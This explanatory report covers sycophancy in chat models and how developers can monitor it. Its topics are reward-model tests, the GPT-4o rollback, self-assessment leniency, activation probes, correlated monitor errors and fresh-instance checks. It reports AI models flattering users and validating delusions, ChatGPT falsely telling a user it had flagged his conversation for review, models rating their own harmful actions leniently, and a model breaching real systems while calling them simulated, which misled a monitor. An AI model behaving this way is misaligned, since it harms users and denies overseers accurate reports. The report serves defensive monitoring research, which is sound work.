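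Choosing the replies that the preference model scored highest (best-of-N) did not substantially change the share of harmful replies. The researchers also simulated one scorer that always avoided harmful replies and another that always chose them, and the real preference model behaved like neither. Best-of-N tests only the top of the ranking, but the result suggests an AUROC not far from 0.5 on these replies. Raw thumbs ratings seemed to favour the harmful replies. This preference model did not, but it also didn't penalise them enough to work as a monitor.

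The labels on some replies are debatable. In one conversation, a user with a report due, who hasn't eaten by early afternoon, asks Claude to decide what to do next. Both replies tell the user to eat first. The one labelled harmful gives firm orders and scored 0.84, while the other returns the decision to the user and scored −0.14. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, raters would choose the firm reply about 73% of the time. Many people would agree with that choice, since the user was hungry and distracted and had asked for a simple instruction, so the preference model's ranking may be more accurate than the label in this case.

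The researchers also found that Opus 4.5 sometimes labelled replies differently for no apparent reason, which would push any measured preference towards zero. The prompts ranged from delusions to household routines, so a penalty for confirming delusions could cancel out a bonus for confident practical advice. Sonnet 4.5 had also already been trained. If its reward resembled this preference model, training would have removed many of the replies that the preference model penalised most, leaving the kind that the preference model doesn't distinguish well.

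Written principles do not necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues deliberately chose 20 values likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write a scoring guide for each without mentioning sycophancy. The guide for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using a language model's scores under each guide as the reward, and compared the result with training on a guide that favoured the opposite value.

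After 1,000 steps, the models trained on the 20 values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test replies, compared with 36.9% for the opposite values and 37.9% for a neutral guide. The gap between the values and their opposites grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 3 points at step 1,000. Training on 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. A developer can at least read a written guide and correct a sentence like the one about social harmony, but can't do the same for a preference hidden in thousands of ratings.

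### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Most of these experiments use public datasets or small models. The sycophantic GPT-4o update is the best-documented case of a reward problem reaching a widely used service. The update added thumbs ratings to the reward, changed the use of memory, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI concluded that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

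This can happen even if neither signal changes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary signal lowers the score of a flattering reply by 0.2 and the thumbs signal raises it by 0.6. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the total bonus for flattery is 0.6w − 0.2(1 − w). This is negative when w is below 0.25 and positive when w is above it, so a small change in w can turn a reward that discourages flattery into one that encourages it.

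OpenAI's tests before the launch gave conflicting results. The user trial generally looked good, and so did automated tests on fixed prompts, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. The safety tests that could block a launch focused on malicious users. The expert testers came closest to identifying the problem, but some were more worried about a change in tone and style, and OpenAI had not explicitly told them to look for sycophancy. The company had research projects on mirroring and emotional reliance, but had not made them part of the launch process.

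The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback, over the next two days and had recognised the problem by Sunday. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. User feedback therefore helped reveal the problem after the full release, although ratings in the trial had not. Complaints in people's own words probably contain information that a thumbs-up doesn't.

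OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish an experiment that trained the same model with and without the thumbs signal, so the signal's contribution is unknown. The company also reported that memory of earlier chats made sycophancy worse in some cases. In its first statement, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

Most of the changes OpenAI announced in its post-mortem concerned the launch process. It would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and offer some users an optional early trial. It also committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the evidence was qualitative and user trials looked good. None of the announced changes removes thumbs ratings from training.

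### Whether newer training has reduced the problem

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how the company trained its next main model directly against sycophancy, by scoring replies for it and using the score as a reward. On prompts resembling real traffic, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the standard GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the version that reasons before answering. In early trials with real users, the standard model's replies were sycophantic 69% less often for free users and 75% less often for paying ones.

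These improvements are large, but the problem in the second calculation above may account for part of them. OpenAI doesn't say whether the scorer that measured the results was independent of the one used in training. If it was the same, the measured fall covers only the kinds of sycophancy that the scorer detects. If the scorer detects 90% of sycophancy and the sycophancy it misses didn't change, a measured fall of 69% would mean a real fall of 62%. If it detects only half, the real fall would be about 35%. In October 2025 OpenAI also reported a 65–80% cut in replies that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations.

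Tests by other researchers also suggest that some newer models are much less sycophantic. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models by asking whether everyday choices were good or bad, then asking again while stating a preference for the opposite answer. The models reversed their opinion in 5% to 56% of replies. All eight commercial models were at or below 17.5%, and more capable models generally reversed less often. Reversals were more common on relationships (32%) than on health (13%).

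Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar spread among 14 models, which agreed inappropriately in 0.2% to 48% of test replies. Placing a short profile of the user just before the message made every model worse, by 7 points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21 for GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model. So even if a reward works well in training on prompts without profiles, the deployed model can become more sycophantic when a memory feature adds profiles.

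A Russian news article, Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (roughly, "AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more"), reports contrary evidence from a Stanford study of known weaknesses in language models. Almost half of the weaknesses had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but sycophancy was one of three that had grown stronger. The findings may conflict because the studies define sycophancy differently, so a developer can't assume that a newer model's reward has solved the problem.

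### Scoring labelled replies with the reward

A developer can test whether its own training reward detects the harm. It should start with conversations labelled by people who did not help produce the training data, and collect several harmful and several harmless replies to the same message in each. The two groups should match in length and writing quality as far as possible, since a reward that prefers long replies could otherwise appear to detect harm. Shapira and colleagues' sets of 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies are a useful example, though replies written on instruction may be cruder than those a deployed model produces.

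The developer then scores every reply with the training reward, using the same conversation history a live monitor would have. Leaving out the history can make the task much harder. When Jiang and colleagues gave two small language models only the replies, without the user's messages, the models' average AUROCs for detecting reversed opinions were 0.59 and 0.54. If the reward combines several signals, the developer should test each signal and the weighted total, because a harmful bonus in one signal can reappear in the total when the weights change.

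Since a low reward counts as a sign of harm, the AUROC here is the share of pairs of one harmful and one harmless reply in which the harmless reply has the higher reward. For example, suppose three replies encourage the electrician to resign over his theory about primes and planets, and their rewards are 1.2, 0.4 and −0.3. Three others explain that the match is probably a coincidence, and their rewards are 0.9, 0.1 and −0.8. The harmless reply has the higher reward in three of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.33.

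The pairs should come from the same conversation. A preference model learns only from differences between replies to one prompt, so its scores for different prompts have no common zero point. The developer can calculate the AUROC within each conversation and average the results. The lack of a common zero point is also a practical weakness when the reward is used as a live monitor, because one threshold has to work for every conversation.

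The test should cover each type of harm separately, with enough replies to distinguish a poor reward from an unlucky sample. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless replies, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04, so 0.42 would be only just distinguishable from chance. With 400 of each, the standard error falls to 0.02. Both figures assume that the replies are independent. Replies to the same message resemble one another, so adding new conversations helps more than adding replies to existing ones.

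Running the test on replies from before reinforcement learning and again on replies from the deployed model shows whether the reward never detected the harm or whether training has already removed the harm it could detect.

| AUROC before training | AUROC on the deployed model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Below 0.5 | The reward favours the harm |
| Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | The reward barely distinguishes harmful replies |
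| High | Near or below 0.5 | Training removed the harm that the reward detects |
| High | High | Training was incomplete, and the reward can still help find the rest |

The same replies can also test a proposed monitor. The developer takes the deployed model's harmful replies that the reward scored above the average for their conversation, and counts how many the monitor flags. A monitor that flags 80% of all harmful replies but only 20% of these misses much of the same harm as the reward.

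## Choosing the model that does the monitoring

A monitor is most useful if it flags the harmful replies that the reward scored highly. Possible monitors range from the chat model itself to a small classifier that does not generate replies. They differ in how well they can follow a conversation and how much they have in common with the chat model.

| Monitor | Has the chat model's own context | Shares its reward training | Shares its pre-training text |
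|---|---|---|---|
| The chat model, in the same conversation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A probe on the chat model's internal activations | Yes | Partly, through the activations | Yes, through the activations |
| A sibling from the same developer | No | Largely | Largely |
| Another developer's model | No | No, though the aims are similar | Probably much of it |
| A small trained classifier | No | Only if its labels come from the reward | Partly, if it starts from a pre-trained model |

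The candidate monitors that share the most with the chat model also tend to have the most information. The chat model itself has already processed every message, any saved memories, and the developer's standing instructions. It is also often more capable than any other model the developer could afford to run on every conversation.

### Self-assessment

In self-assessment, Claude responds to a short instruction with a brief report on the conversation. This takes little compute because of the key–value cache, which stores the intermediate results that a language model computes for each token it reads and reuses for every token it writes. A separate monitor has to process the whole conversation again. If a conversation is 20,000 tokens long and the instruction and report total 110, a separate monitor processes about 180 times as many new tokens as self-assessment.

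When a chat model assesses its own conversations, the monitoring improves whenever the model does, whereas a fixed monitor may fall behind. OpenAI tested three of its own models and found that the newest judged conversations best, which suggests that capability matters.

Zhang and colleagues compared self-assessment with a classifier that was itself a prompted language model, so the 78% they report measures agreement, not sensitivity. Suppose the classifier flags 700 of 1,000 harmful conversations, and self-assessment flags 546 of those 700. The comparison gives no information about the other 300, so the sensitivity of self-assessment could be anywhere from 55%, if it catches none of them, to 85%, if it catches them all. Any it did catch would count as false positives, because the comparison uses the classifier's verdicts as the truth. Self-assessment did find some misuse that the classifier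 missed, but the share it catches is unknown. Anthropic has also used self-assessment to improve its other classifiers.

Claude can report misuse by a user without implying that its own reply was bad, especially if it refused, but to report sycophancy it would have to conclude that its reply was wrong. In the conversation about the man's silent sister, the context contains all the evidence a monitor needs, but also ten turns in which the model interpreted that evidence in the man's favour. To report the sycophancy, the same model would have to reject its own interpretations.

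### Leniency towards the model's own output

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI judge their own actions more leniently, mostly on coding and on tasks where the model operates tools such as email. Each model rated actions that appeared in different places in the prompt. In the baseline, the action appeared in a new context, inside a user message. In the previous-turn format, which corresponds to self-assessment, the action appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and a follow-up message asked for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply.

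In one experiment, models wrote patches for real software problems and rated whether each patch was correct. Automated tests determined which patches worked. The baseline ratings separated working patches from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.99, which fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. These drops matter at the thresholds a live service would use. If the ratings followed bell curves, a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate would catch 83% of failing patches in the baseline, 37% in the previous-turn format and 28% in the same-turn format.

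The models mainly overrated their failing patches, and changed their ratings of working ones less. In a security test, comments planted in the code led models to write insecure patches. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch if the prompt format implied that it had written the patch itself. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large shifts towards a harsher rating were five to ten times rarer. Giving a model more room to reason before rating did not consistently help.

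Telling a model who wrote the text had much less effect. When the action stayed in the user's message and only the stated author changed, average ratings typically stayed within half a point out of 10. Anthropic's test of Mythos 5.1 used this weaker cue, naming Claude as the author in the prompt, and found leniency of 0.1 points. That small result gives little reassurance about self-assessment, where the structure of the conversation makes the model's authorship clear.

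The leniency is also easy to miss in testing, because developers usually test monitors on a fixed set of labelled transcripts that another model or a person wrote. When Khullar and colleagues inserted another model's patches into the conversation as though the monitor had written them, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both formats. It fell to 0.89 or 0.92 only when the model rated patches it had written itself. A developer relying on pre-written transcripts would therefore have expected 0.99.

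The same mistake can lead to the wrong threshold. Suppose harmful replies in the test set have an average risk score of 7, with a standard deviation of 1, and the developer flags everything above 6. The monitor catches 84% of the harmful replies. If the model's own harmful replies average 5.5 in live use, the same threshold catches 31%. To test self-assessment properly, a developer has to generate conversations with the current chat model rather than reuse an older model's transcripts, ask the current model for an assessment in each conversation, and then have people label the results.

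These experiments used short, simple tasks, mostly in coding, and did not cover long exchanges. Models were similarly lenient when rating essays for harmfulness, but nobody has measured how lenient they are when rating responses for flattery or for validating delusions.

Some evidence from a long task comes from Anthropic's September 2026 analysis of incidents where Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The instructions had said there was no internet access, and Claude Mythos 5 kept describing the real internet as a simulation. When researchers later showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate instances of Mythos 5, those instances judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In the original context, the model had clearly said it was dealing with real systems in about 1% of its steps.

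That gap exaggerates the effect of context, because researchers asked the separate instances directly, while the original model's comments were unprompted. But the original model's answers to direct questions also changed. The share acknowledging possible real-world effects peaked at about 88% soon after the model committed to its plan, and later fell close to zero. The model also acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not see, compared with 13% otherwise. Because self-assessments go to the operator, they may be more guarded.

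Khullar and colleagues recommend copying the transcript into a new context, which removes most of this leniency but gives up the savings from the cache. A new context doesn't remove a preference for flattery that is built into the model's parameters. The chat model's words can also persuade a separate monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors read Mythos 5's reasoning, accepted its claim that the environment was simulated, and would have missed the incident. A monitor reading nine confident replies about the electrician's theory could make a similar mistake.

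### Probes on internal activations

A developer can also use what happens inside the chat model without asking for its opinion. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that learns which patterns in those numbers go with a given behaviour. In its simplest form it computes

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

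where h is the list of activations, w gives each of them a weight and b is a constant.

In *MONICA*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained such probes to detect sycophancy in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong option. They labelled a response sycophantic if the model chose that option and non-sycophantic if it chose the right answer despite the hint. A separate language model then picked out the sentences that best showed each pattern, and the researchers used these to build 2,000 examples of each kind. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, probes on the middle and later layers classified more than 80% of validation examples correctly.

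The probe's labels came from an answer key, so it did not learn its standard from anyone's approval. It does depend on which distinctions the chat model's activations preserve. Reward training might teach a model to call a flattering reply good while its activations still distinguish flattery from honest praise. A probe could then detect flattery that the model's self-assessment would not reveal. But the probe cannot detect that a user's belief is false if the model's activations contain no sign of it.

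Hu and colleagues found it hard to distinguish sycophantic responses from others using the activations of a whole response, because a few telling sentences were diluted by many ordinary ones. For example, suppose 3 sentences out of 60 each raise the score by two standard deviations, and the random variation is independent across sentences. A probe would then have an AUROC of 0.92 for distinguishing one of those sentences from an ordinary one, but only 0.71 for distinguishing whole responses by their average score.

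The researchers therefore scored short stretches of text as the model wrote them. This works when a single sentence gives in to the user's hint, but the conversation about the sister contains only mild signs that accumulate. A probe for that kind of harm would need to combine its scores across the conversation.

Only someone with access to the activations can run a probe, so most outsiders can't use one on commercial models. The developer also has to check the probe, and usually retrain it, whenever the chat model changes. The published accuracy was measured on multiple-choice questions with a small model, so it doesn't show whether a probe would recognise fostered dependence or excessive praise in a real conversation.

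### How often different models make the same mistakes

Using another model avoids the problem of a model judging its own words, but the two may still miss the same conversations. Let p be the share of harmful conversations that each of two monitors misses, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. If ρ is 0, knowing that one monitor missed a conversation tells you nothing about the other. If ρ is 1, they miss exactly the same conversations. The share that both miss is

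p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two monitors each miss a share p of harmful conversations and their errors have correlation ρ, both miss a share p² + ρp(1 − p). The first term is the share both would miss if their errors were independent. The second is the covariance of the misses, because a yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p). If each monitor misses 40%, both miss 16% when their errors are independent and 30.4% (0.16 + 0.6 × 0.24) when their errors correlate at 0.6. In the correlated case, an added monitor that catches 60% of harmful conversations overall catches only 24% of the ones the existing monitor missed.

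Correlations this high are common on other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, when both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

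On the Hugging Face leaderboard, pairs of models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and sharing a base architecture added about 8 more points. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A stronger monitor should miss fewer harmful interactions, but its remaining mistakes may be more similar to the chat model's mistakes.

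ρ measures how often two models go wrong on the same case, which is different from how often they agree on a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues came closer to measuring ρ in a task where 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. They subtracted a human rating from each model's rating. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these differences correlated at about 0.65. Part of that correlation may come from the human ratings, since one odd human rating shifts both models' differences in the same direction.

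The researchers also graded models against another model's answers. This overrated models less accurate than the one supplying the answers, especially those related to it, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct. A monitor that shares an error with the chat model would likewise pass a reply that confirms that error to the user.

Newer studies of other tasks also found correlated errors between models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough estimates of quantities, and their errors correlated at 0.59 between different models and 0.91 between two answers from the same model.

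With correlations like these, adding more monitors soon stops helping. If n estimates have equally large errors and every pair correlates at ρ, averaging them reduces the variance of the error only as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates would. Thirty different models correlating at 0.59 are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and thirty answers from one model, correlating at 0.91, are worth about 1.1. In the estimation study, averaging thirty answers from one model typically reduced the error by 1.7%, whereas unbiased, independent answers would have reduced it by at least 74%. Running the same monitor several times and combining the results is therefore of little use against a consistent blind spot.

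*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) directly tested panels of models on judging whether one sentence follows from another or best explains it. Nine models from seven families gave the equivalent of about 2.2 independent votes, and no way of weighting the models could recover a third vote. Each item had a hundred human judgments, so unusual individual ratings are less likely to explain this result than the résumé study's.

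*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that the errors of Claude and Gemini correlated at only 0.12 across 62 tasks, while the errors of a group of less accurate models correlated at 0.90 on average. This is the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found about accurate models, and it conflicts with the correlation of 0.74 between Claude and Gemini in the forecasting study. The correlation seems to depend heavily on the task, so a figure from one task is a poor predictor of the correlation on another.

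The developer's name isn't a reliable guide to independence either. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) calls company and architecture labels weak proxies for independence and argues for measuring how models behave. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though the two models have no publicly stated relationship.

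None of these studies measured correlated misses on harmful conversations, but a developer can do so with its own labelled set. Suppose two monitors each miss 80 of 200 harmful conversations, and 60 of those 80 are the same. Then the miss rate p is 0.4, the share missed by both is 0.3, and the correlation ρ is (0.3 − 0.16)/0.24, or 0.58. Some of this correlation will come from subtle cases that are difficult for any monitor, rather than from shared training, but harm that both monitors miss goes undetected either way.

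### Unfamiliar failures and unfamiliar chat models

A small classifier trained on independent labels may share little with the chat model's reward, but it learns from examples of harm that someone has already recognised and can fail on anything else. This is hard to test with commercial classifiers because their training data already covers most known kinds of harm. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own classifiers on about 85,000 conversations that left out seven kinds of failure, then tested them on those seven (*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*).

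The table shows the share of harmful conversations that monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, caught while flagging 1% of familiar harmless ones.

| Monitor | Familiar harm | Extreme sycophancy | Attempts to control the user | Average of seven unfamiliar failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trained classifier | 90.8% | 49.9% | 82.7% | 38.8% |
| Five trained classifiers, using the highest score | 90.3% | 48.2% | 80.4% | 37.1% |
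| One trained classifier plus two anomaly detectors | 91.1% | 59.9% | 89.7% | 45.7% |
| General model prompted with written principles | 50.1% | 20.2% | 13.8% | 18.2% |

The trained classifier's sensitivity fell by more than half on unfamiliar failures. It still caught most controlling replies, perhaps because they resembled the harmful replies in its training data, but it missed almost all cases where a model deceived the user about its use of software tools. Adding four more classifiers didn't help, because the scores of all five were highly correlated.

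The anomaly detectors measure how much a conversation differs from the training data. One measures how unlikely the words are under a language model trained on safe conversations, and the other measures how far the classifier's activations are from their usual range. Together they raised the average by 7 percentage points and the figure for extreme sycophancy by 10. In another model family, a classifier with anomaly detection matched or beat a classifier about twenty times its size that lacked it.

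But harmless conversations can also be unusual. When Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, the combination that included the activation-based detector flagged 98.4% of them. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to that detector's reference data cut this to 7.6%. The same adjustment could hide a harm that the reward encourages. If a developer builds the reference data from the deployed model's ordinary conversations, and warm validation is common in them, the detector will treat it as normal.

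The prompted general model did worst, but this may not count against choosing a more capable monitor. The model was small, and the researchers had trained it only to follow instructions, without safety data. It also gave some harmless conversations very poor scores, so holding false positives to 1% required a threshold so strict that it missed most of the harm. All the trained monitors improved with size, and current commercial models are much larger.

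Trained detectors also lose accuracy when the chat model changes. Jiang and colleagues studied models that reverse an opinion to suit the user. Detectors trained on one family of chat models had an average AUROC of 0.67 on new topics within that family and 0.60 on other families. A detector trained on Google's open Gemma models scored 0.54 on OpenAI's GPT models, close to chance. Detectors trained on GPT or Gemini replies transferred somewhat better to an open family, perhaps because the sycophancy in those replies is subtler, so the detector has to learn more general signs of it.

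Training on several families improved the results considerably. Detectors trained on two open families reached 0.87 on a third, and those trained on nine open models reached 0.79 on five GPT models. Most of this gain came from pooling the data, and the researchers' method added about 1 to 2 percentage points. The two sets of figures come from different tests, and some of the improvement may be due to more training data.

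Jiang and colleagues also found that sycophancy was easiest to detect in the models that reversed their opinions most often, possibly because their flattery was more formulaic. For GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, every detector performed close to chance. If this pattern holds, training that reduces sycophancy will also make what remains harder for a small classifier to detect, and developers should expect to collect new labels for each new chat model. The detectors in this study were given only the reply, so a classifier given the whole conversation might do better.

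### Weighing capability against independence

The best monitor to add is the one that catches the most harm in conversations that the reward and any existing monitors missed, at a false-positive rate reviewers can handle. This measure accounts for both capability and independence, since a weak monitor would miss most of that harm, as would a capable one that is closely related to the reward or existing monitors and so misses the same things.

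For a worked example, suppose the reward fails to penalise 40% of harmful replies. A sibling of the chat model misses only 20%, but its misses correlate with the reward's at 0.6. Another developer's model misses 35%, with a correlation of 0.1. When two miss rates p and q differ, the share that both miss is

pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

Of all harmful replies, 19.8% get past both the reward and the sibling, while 16.3% get past both the reward and the other developer's model. The sibling catches 51% of the harmful replies that the reward misses, and the other developer's model catches 59%, although the sibling is the better monitor overall. The other developer's model would remain the better choice until its miss rate rose to about 43%, more than twice the sibling's. If the sibling's correlation with the reward were 0.4 instead of 0.6, 15.8% of harmful replies would get past both it and the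 reward, and the sibling would be the slightly better choice.

Measuring a difference of this size takes about 400 harmful conversations that the reward missed. With that many, the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 percentage points if the two monitors' results are treated as independent samples. A developer that plans to run two monitors and review anything either one flags should compare pairs of monitors at the same total number of false alarms. Two monitors that each flag 1% of harmless conversations will together flag about 2% if their false alarms are unrelated, but only about 1.4% if their false alarms correlate at 0.6.

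A developer without enough labelled misses has to choose a monitor based on the kind of harm. For misuse that reward training has taught the model to refuse, capability and context probably matter more than independence, so having the model monitor itself is sensible. For sycophancy, fostered dependence and other harms that the reward may have encouraged, a somewhat less capable monitor from another developer is a sensible choice. That monitor still has to follow a long conversation, because if its scores are close to chance, it adds almost nothing, however independent it is.

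## Checking an output with a separate instance

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario, ended a three-week delusional exchange with ChatGPT after another company's model gave a fresh assessment of its claims. The exchange began with a question about pi. ChatGPT praised his idea that numbers might change over time, named the resulting theory "chronoarithmics" and told him that together they had broken modern encryption. He wrote to warn security agencies in Canada and the United States. According to *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025), the conversation ran to more than a million words over 300 hours.

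Brooks had doubts throughout. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in his lawsuit against OpenAI, alleges that he asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times and that it reassured him every time. Milton's *Man vs. Machine* (2026) reports that he also consulted Google's Gemini twice. The first time, he described the theory in a leading way, and Gemini replied that if it was viable, his mind was "almost unprecedented in human history". On 24 May he opened a new Gemini chat and asked, as a hypothetical, how likely such a framework was to be wrong. Gemini put the odds of a real discovery at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". For the next half hour he passed each model's replies to the other, until he could no longer believe ChatGPT.

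Both Gemini checks used another company's model, so using one was not enough by itself. Between the checks, both the chat and the wording of the question changed. One case can't show which change mattered more, or whether a new ChatGPT session would have worked as well.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later studied the whole exchange and ran OpenAI's published classifiers on part of it. CTV News quotes the results from Brooks's lawsuit, which credits "an independent investigator" without naming Adler. In one conversation with more than 200 messages from ChatGPT, the classifiers flagged 83% of those messages for over-validating Brooks, more than 85% for unwavering agreement and more than 90% for affirming that he was unique. These rates come from a single conversation already known to be harmful. Without the rates for ordinary enthusiastic conversations about mathematics,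 nobody can tell how often the same classifiers would raise false alarms.

Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers able to detect the over-validation, but that their output was not connected to the rest of its safety process. ChatGPT repeatedly told Brooks that it had flagged the conversation for human review, but OpenAI confirmed to Adler that the model could not do this. The company said that the exchange involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the model responds to people in distress.

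### How the check works

In a cross-instance check, the monitor sends part of a conversation to an instance that took no part in it and requests a judgment. In the electrician's conversation, the monitor first extracts a claim that someone could judge without reading the rest, for example that the gaps between prime numbers match the distances of several planets and moons because of an undiscovered physical law.

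It then gives the claim to a new instance that has no memory of the user. Opening a new chat isn't always enough. In April 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a feature that carries details from earlier chats into later ones, so a new session in the same account may still contain some of the history.

The question should not suggest its own answer. "How important is this discovery?" implies that there is a discovery, and "What is wrong with this theory?" implies that there is a mistake. A neutral version would be "How likely is it that the match reflects a physical law rather than coincidence, and what evidence would distinguish the two?" It would leave out the electrician's hopes and the chat model's praise. Even the question that helped Brooks leaned slightly negative, since he asked for the odds that the framework was wrong. A developer can test the wording on surprising but true claims to check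 that the judge doesn't reject every unusual idea, since such a judge would have disagreed with ChatGPT about Brooks without assessing anything.

Next, the monitor compares the new instance's verdict with the position the chat model took in its reply. If the new instance gives the physical law a 1% chance of being true, the two clearly disagree, and the monitor escalates the conversation to a person or to a model that reads more of it. Agreement is weaker evidence, because related models often make the same mistakes.

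Asking the chat model to reconsider is a poor way to settle a disagreement. When Brooks confronted ChatGPT with Gemini's answers, ChatGPT first defended the theory and later apologised at length. By then Brooks had made clear that he no longer believed it, so the apology may have been another case of agreeing with the user.

### Four kinds of independence

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) distinguishes four ways a reviewer can be independent of the model whose output it reviews: context, temporal, structural and model independence. Temporal independence concerns repeated reviews, and structural independence concerns the reviewer's role.

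| Kind | What it requires | How a check can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The reviewer has not seen the conversation that produced the output | The question comes in the same chat, or a memory feature carries details over |
| Repetition | The reviewer has not seen its own earlier reviews of the output | The developer asks it to look again in the same session |
| Role | The reviewer is not subordinate to the model it reviews | Its instructions make it an assistant to that model |
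| Model | The reviewer is a different model, usually from another developer | The service runs a second copy of the chat model |

When Brooks asked ChatGPT whether he was deluded, the answer had none of these four kinds of independence, while his final Gemini chat began with all of them. Once he started relaying ChatGPT's rebuttals, the Gemini chat contained both ChatGPT's arguments and Gemini's own earlier verdict, so it lost its independence of context and repetition. Gemini didn't change its verdict, but a less consistent model might have.

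Song also describes an earlier pilot in which a verifier checked a worker model's output and a director checked the verifier. The later models could see the earlier conclusions and simply confirmed them. When a monitor escalates a disagreement, it should therefore hide the first verdict from the second reviewer.

### Whether a fresh session finds more errors

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested context independence on 30 pieces of work written by Claude Opus 4.6: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in all. Claude then reviewed each piece three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 360 review sessions. The paper first appeared in March 2026, and the October follow-up added 540 sessions with three models from OpenAI and Google, bringing the total to 900.

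The experiments scored each review by F1, which combines the share of reported errors that are real (precision, the same quantity as positive predictive value) with the share of real errors that the review reports (recall, or sensitivity):

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of planted errors found, FP the number of other points raised and FN the number of planted errors missed. A typical fresh-session review found 1.4 of the five errors, missed 3.6 and raised 3.1 other points, which gives 2.8/9.5, or about 29%. F1 gives no credit for leaving sound material unflagged, so it can't be converted into a false-positive rate for a live monitor.

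The table shows averages across sessions, in percent.

| Reviewer | What it saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, same session | The whole conversation | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| Claude, same session again | The conversation and its first review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |
| Claude, new session | The work and the original request | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Claude, new session | The work alone | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
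| GPT-5.4 | The work alone | 27.5 | 39.8 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The work alone | 29.2 | 29.3 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | The work alone | 34.2 | 23.9 | 27.0 |

The original paper reported that a fresh session beat all three alternatives, but it had tested only the first of the three runs. In that run, the fresh session scored 37.2% and same-session review scored 25.7%. Song later found that 92% of the findings in one same-session run appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Nobody could confirm that those findings came from a model, so Song excluded the run. The fresh session then scored 28.6% against 27.1% for same-session review, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.26) but would have been if the doubtful run had been included.

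The evidence was stronger for the comparison with a second review in the same session, which scored 21.7% against the separate instance's 28.6% (p = 0.004). The second review mostly added false alarms. Developers therefore have a reason not to ask a model to check again in the same chat, though the reviews also differed in language, which may have affected the scores.

These results seem to conflict with those of Khullar and colleagues, who found that models rated their own failing patches much more accurately in a new context. The tasks may explain the difference. Khullar's models gave one overall rating, which general leniency can easily shift. Song's models had to list specific errors, so their main difficulty may have been noticing them.

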